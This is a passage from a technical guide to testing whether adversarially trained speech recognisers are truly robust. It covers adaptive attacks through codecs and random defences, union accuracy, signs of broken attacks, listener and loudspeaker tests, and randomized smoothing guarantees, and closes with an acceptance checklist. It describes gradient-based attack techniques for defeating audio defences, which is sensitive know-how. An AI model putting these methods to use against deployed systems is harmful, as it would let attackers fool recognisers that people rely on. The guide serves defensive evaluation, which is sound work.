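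The rebuilding attack also makes changes too large for a small waveform set. In tests on a different recogniser, its output had an average SNR of only 8.7 dB. Chen and colleagues tried adding it to adversarial training, which is the closest they came to training on two kinds of attack. The model became no more robust to it and lost a lot of clean accuracy. They suspect that the heavy distortion reduced clean accuracy, and that the attack's examples only barely fool the model, which makes them poor approximations of the worst case. Random noise and feature compression each raised accuracy against the attack to about 40%, with no training on its examples.

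## Testing whether the trained model is robust

Adversarial training loss can't establish that a model is robust, because it covers only the perturbations that the training search found. Anyone deciding whether to accept the model needs a separate test with stronger attacks and recordings that are new to the model. Writing down the perturbation sets, budgets and required accuracy beforehand makes it harder to relax the standard after seeing the results. Testing on more clips gives a more precise estimate of accuracy. If a model gets 70% of 100 clips right under attack, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points. With 1,000 clips, it is about 3.

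### Clean performance and a control

The first measurement is the error rate without an attack, on both quiet recordings and ones with the noise expected in use. Two comparison models trained on the same speech make the result easier to interpret. One is trained ordinarily, to show how much adversarial training reduced accuracy. The other is trained on randomly distorted recordings, to show whether searching for worst-case perturbations achieved more than random changes, which take less computation.

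Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, measured how well that second model resists attack. They trained four recognisers on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, with and without added background noise, echo and speed changes, and ran 300 targeted attacks on each using Carlini and Wagner's method. The table shows results for ordinary training before the slash and augmented training after it. The last column shows how far the perturbation's peak is below the speech's peak, so a lower number means the attacker needed a louder perturbation.

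| Recogniser | Clean WER (%) | Successful attacks (%) | Perturbation below speech (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 3.11 / 2.95 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 35.4 / 35.4 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, first version | 8.18 / 8.57 | 88.3 / 74.0 | 27.2 / 23.9 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, second version | 9.23 / 10.01 | 98.3 / 96.0 | 42.0 / 37.7 |
| Transformer | 9.90 / 8.51 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 56.3 / 54.9 |

Noise augmentation helped the two sequence-to-sequence models, but attackers still succeeded at least 96% of the time on three of the four recognisers. Pizzi and colleagues nonetheless conclude that it improves robustness and should be standard. The wav2vec 2.0 results look erratic. Speed changes alone forced the attacker to use a louder perturbation (29.6 dB), but adding noise and echo removed that gain, which may reflect variation between training runs. An adversarially trained model should clearly beat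 this augmentation-only control under the same attacks. If it doesn't, searching for adversarial perturbations during training has added no benefit.

### Attacking harder than in training

The test attack needs more steps and more random restarts than the training search. Zhang and colleagues' deepfake detector, for example, looked much safer under a two-step attack than under a five-step one. A practical rule is to keep doubling both the steps and the restarts until accuracy stops falling.

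Running one attack for more steps is still not enough to test robustness. Liao and colleagues created several attacks on the undefended Whisper-small and tested each on a version trained against waveform perturbations. The table gives WER in percent.

| Attack | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 5.72 |
| Short sound placed before the speech | 99.52 | 6.11 |
| PGD | 61.06 | 8.69 |
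| PGD-type attack with momentum | 77.65 | 16.20 |
| The same, also using gradients at nearby points | 78.84 | 30.29 |
| Change to learned representations | 75.43 | 71.26 |

The attack that most damaged the undefended model had almost no effect on the defended one. Among the attacks that add a small perturbation to the speech, the strongest raised the defended model's WER about eight times as much as PGD did. A developer who tested only with PGD would have missed this larger increase, even leaving aside changes to representations.

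### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker computes gradients through the whole system, including any filter, codec or added noise in front of the model. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If a step has no useful gradient, the attacker runs it normally but replaces its derivative with that of a similar, smoother function.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used these techniques to attack nine image defences from a single conference. Seven relied on missing, random or unusable gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. PGD-based adversarial training was not among the seven, which is a good reason to prefer it, but adding preprocessing can bring the problem back.

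Writing an adaptive attack used to take an expert's time. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents could do it, and the best agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 taken from real research code. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so a tester should assume that attackers can easily get an adaptive attack. The tester can also use an agent to write one for the test.

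The adaptive attacks should separately test perturbations added to the waveform, perturbed spectrograms turned back into audio, and altered representations passed through a vocoder. Each attack needs its own perturbation budget because the units differ, and matching speech quality is one way to make the budgets comparable. If the system accepts only audio, every attack must produce an audio file. If the model fails, the developer can use the separate results to decide which kind of perturbation to add to training.

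### Counting only the clips that survive everything

An attacker can try several methods on the same clip and needs only one to work, so robustness should be measured by union accuracy, the share of clips the model gets right under every attack. In this example, a tick marks a correct answer.

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
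| No attack | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 90% |
| Waveform | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 70% |
| Spectrogram | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 80% |
| Vocoder | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| All of them | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 50% |

Accuracy averages 70% over the three attacks and falls to 60% under the strongest, the vocoder attack, but the model classifies only five clips (50%) correctly under all three. The 10-point difference comes from clip 3, on which the vocoder attack fails and the other two succeed. For transcripts, the equivalent is to take each clip's highest WER under any attack, then average over clips.

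Mousavi and colleagues report union accuracy for their steadied wav2vec 2.0 network. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that chooses step sizes automatically. The margin attack pushes the correct answer's score below a wrong answer's, the movement attack shifts the internal representation as far as possible, and the masking attack hides the perturbation under louder speech. The table gives accuracy in percent.

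| Attack | Keywords | Intent | Speaker | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 69.5 | 73.1 | 40.5 | 34.7 |
| Margin | 68.4 | 68.3 | 42.2 | 32.1 |
| Movement | 76.7 | 84.6 | 51.8 | 44.3 |
| Masking | 79.5 | 86.3 | 53.0 | 45.8 |
| All four | 67.4 | 66.7 | 37.7 | 29.6 |

On keyword spotting, 67.4% of clips survive all four attacks, one percentage point below the result for the strongest attack alone. The four attacks therefore defeat mostly the same clips. If each had defeated different clips, only about 17% would have survived, given the clean accuracy of 92.3%. The overlap is probably because all four attacks add a waveform perturbation within the same 30 dB limit. An attack through a vocoder would add more to the test than a fifth waveform attack. AutoPGD is the strongest attack on speaker identification, and the margin attack is the strongest on the other three tasks.

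### Signs of false robustness

A high score can mean that the model is robust or that the attack is broken. Athalye and colleagues list five results that point to a broken attack:

- A single-step attack does more damage than one with many steps.
- An attack prepared on another model does more damage than one with full access to the model under test.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some clips.
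- Random sampling finds harmful perturbations where the gradient search finds none.
- A much larger budget doesn't do much more damage.

The third is easy to check in audio. An SNR limit of 0 dB lets an attacker erase the speech, so if a recogniser still transcribes it correctly at that limit, the attack's search is faulty.

Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, which reports test results for the recogniser Deep Speech 2, contains an example of the last sign. Untargeted PGD produced a WER of 46% at both 30 dB and 20 dB, although the second limit allows ten times the power. Targeted attacks at the same limits, with random phrases as targets, produced WERs of 102% and 103% when scored against the words actually spoken. Those perturbations would also have worked as untargeted attacks, so the untargeted search had missed much stronger perturbations within the same limits. A defended version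 of the model had a WER of about 50% under the untargeted attack and 100% under the targeted one.

The five signs can justify rejecting a result, but their absence doesn't prove that a model is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examined a defence for image networks that shows none of the signs. It adds random noise to the network's weights or internal values. In one test, the noise raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attacker averaged 25 gradients at each step, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than without the defence.

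### When the best defence depends on the attack

*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested a defence that passes incoming audio through a neural codec before recognition. The codec turns the audio into vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Each additional codebook encodes what the previous ones left out. With few codebooks, the codec discards fine detail, which may include the perturbation but also some of the speech.

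They first ran ordinary PGD on the recogniser, leaving the codec out of the attack. They then included the codec, treating it as if it left the audio unchanged when computing gradients, and averaged over eight slightly noisy copies. The table gives Whisper-base's WER in percent. The codecs use similar bitrates, except MP3, whose bitrate is higher.

| Defence | Codec left out of attack, ε = 0.001 | Codec included, ε = 0.005 | Codec included, ε = 0.01 | Codec included, ε = 0.02 |
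|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 19.59 | 59.15 | 104.69 | 107.46 |
| Opus | 19.22 | 21.87 | 32.57 | 55.08 |
| EnCodec | 10.53 | 7.10 | 11.15 | 24.66 |
| DAC | 11.07 | 7.03 | 8.70 | 16.09 |
| Mimi | 8.94 | 7.04 | 10.77 | 23.15 |

Of the three neural codecs (the last three rows), Mimi is the best defence against the first attack and DAC is the worst. Against the second attack with the largest budget, DAC is clearly the best. The budget changed as well as the attack, so the attack may not be the only reason DAC went from worst to best.

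In the second column of results, the attacker knew about the codec and had five times the budget, yet did less damage to all three neural codecs than the simpler attack did. This should worry a tester more than the change in order. Every perturbation from the simpler attack was still allowed, so a working search would have done at least as much damage.

The search fails because picking the nearest codebook entry gives no useful gradient. Suppose a codebook has only the entries 0 and 1, and the encoder's value is 0.4. The codec outputs 0, and it still outputs 0 if the encoder's value changes slightly, so the true gradient is zero. Treating the output as equal to the input gives a gradient, but that gradient has nothing to do with the codebook.

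Prescott and colleagues' third attack replaces the choice with a weighted average. For a value r and codebook entries e_j, the weights are

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\|r-e_j\|^2/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-\|r-e_k\|^2/\tau}}$$

With τ = 1, the two entries get weights of 0.55 and 0.45, so the output is 0.45 and changes smoothly with the input. With τ = 0.1, the output is 0.12, closer to the real codec's output of 0. The attack lowers τ from 1 to 0.1 as it runs, and the final test uses the real codec.

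This third attack generally caused the highest WER of the three at ε = 0.005. A moderate number of codebooks often gave the lowest WER under the first attack, but that advantage largely disappeared under the third, where adding codebooks mostly lowered WER or made little difference. A developer who had tuned the codec against the first attack would have chosen a setting that didn't help against a better-informed attacker. Prescott and colleagues did not tune the schedule for τ to each codec, so an attacker who did could probably raise WER further.

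### Listeners and loudspeakers

People have to listen to the attacked clips to check that they still contain the same words, because if listeners also hear a changed word, the model hasn't made a recognition error by transcribing it. Automatic scores help screen large numbers of clips first. On about four hours of Polish speech attacked at 27 dB, Nafez and colleagues measured an intelligibility score (STOI) of 0.97 out of 1 and a quality score (PESQ) of 3.0 on a scale that ends at about 4.5. They attribute the lower quality mainly to a faint hiss in the pauses between words.

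Having listeners write down what they hear shows directly which words they heard, but testing whether they notice the attack requires a different task. Schwarzer and colleagues used both tasks, and added two pairs with an obvious attack to catch listeners who weren't paying attention. A test needs many clips as well as many listeners. Everyone in their study judged the same 12 pairs, so a few unusually easy or hard pairs could have shifted the result.

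Playback conditions also matter. In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (2026), 112 students used headphones or a loudspeaker at a fixed volume and rated the audibility of noise from 1 to 7. They heard the full mixture the model received, not the perturbation alone. This is the right choice because speech can mask a perturbation that is obvious by itself.

If the system listens through a microphone, the tester should also play the attacks through a loudspeaker and record them, along with the clean clips for comparison. Attacks prepared only for sound files may fail in a room for reasons unrelated to the model. *AS2T* (2022), an attack on speaker recognition, addresses this by applying several randomly chosen distortions, such as background noise, at every search step and averaging the loss over them. The test should use attacks prepared this way and cover several rooms, distances and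 devices. The digital test is still needed, because a model that passes the loudspeaker test can fail on uploaded files.

### What a guarantee adds

All these tests can find a weakness, but none can prove that there isn't one. Randomised smoothing can, within limits. It adds random noise to many copies of a recording, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives that answer with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no perturbation with a norm below R can change the result:

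$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so p = 0.84 gives R ≈ σ. The guarantee holds against any method of attack, because a small perturbation hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies. In practice, p is an estimate from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee has a small probability of being wrong, which the tester chooses.

Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, applied randomized smoothing to one-second keywords and five-second environmental sounds. On keywords, the smoothed model classified about 92% of clips correctly with a nonzero guarantee. But the median guarantee covered only perturbations at least 66 to 84 dB quieter than the keyword, depending on the noise level σ. A perturbation 66 dB quieter than the keyword has about 1/63 the amplitude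 of one 30 dB quieter. For environmental sounds, the range was 73 to 91 dB. It was higher because those clips are longer, and a fixed radius R is a smaller share of a longer recording's norm.

More computation would not close the gap. Park and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies. Even if the model gives the same answer for all of them, the highest p that result can support is 0.9993, which gives R = 3.2σ. Their median results already reach this limit. A million copies would raise the limit to about 4.35σ, a gain of less than 3 dB. Adding more noise would also increase R, but to cover a 30 dB perturbation of a one-second clip with 10,000 copies, σ would have to be 1.25 times the RMS of the speech, so the model would have to recognise words in noise louder than the voice.

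The guarantee also covers only perturbations to whichever representation the noise is added to, the waveform or the log-mel features. On environmental sounds with σ = 0.02, Park and colleagues certified 68.42% of clips with feature noise and 65.53% with waveform noise, but the higher figure doesn't mean better protection against altered sound. Neither guarantee comes close to covering vocoder speech, because the difference between it and the original has more energy than the speech itself.

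Transcripts are harder still, because there is often no majority to choose. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that 100 noisy copies of a sentence typically produced 100 different transcripts, so they voted word by word over 16 copies instead. Combined with training on noisy speech, this vote raised DeepSpeech2's WER from 8% to 14% without an attack, but lowered it from 89% to 46% under adaptive PGD at 30 dB. These test results show useful protection but don't guarantee it.

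Olivier and Raj also prove a guarantee for transcripts. If more than half of the noisy copies give a transcript within a chosen WER of some reference sentence, the same remains true after any sufficiently small perturbation. Computing the guarantee takes tens of thousands of runs per sentence, which they considered infeasible for a large recogniser. The reference is the model's own voted transcript, which may already contain errors, so the guarantee only limits how far an attack can move the output.

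### Acceptance checklist

Accept the model only if all of these hold:

1. Its error rate without an attack is within the agreed limit, on quiet and noisy recordings.
2. It clearly beats a model trained with random noise under the same attacks.
3. More steps and restarts no longer lower its accuracy.
4. The attacks used the model's weights and took every part of the defence into account.
5. The attacks covered waveform, spectrogram and representation changes, each with its own budget.
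6. The share of clips that survive every attack meets the target, even at the low end of the margin of error.
7. None of the five signs of a broken attack appears, and accuracy collapses when the budget is large enough.
8. Listeners still write down the original words. If secrecy matters to the attacker, they also report whether they notice the change.
9. For a system with a microphone, the result holds when the attacks come through a loudspeaker.
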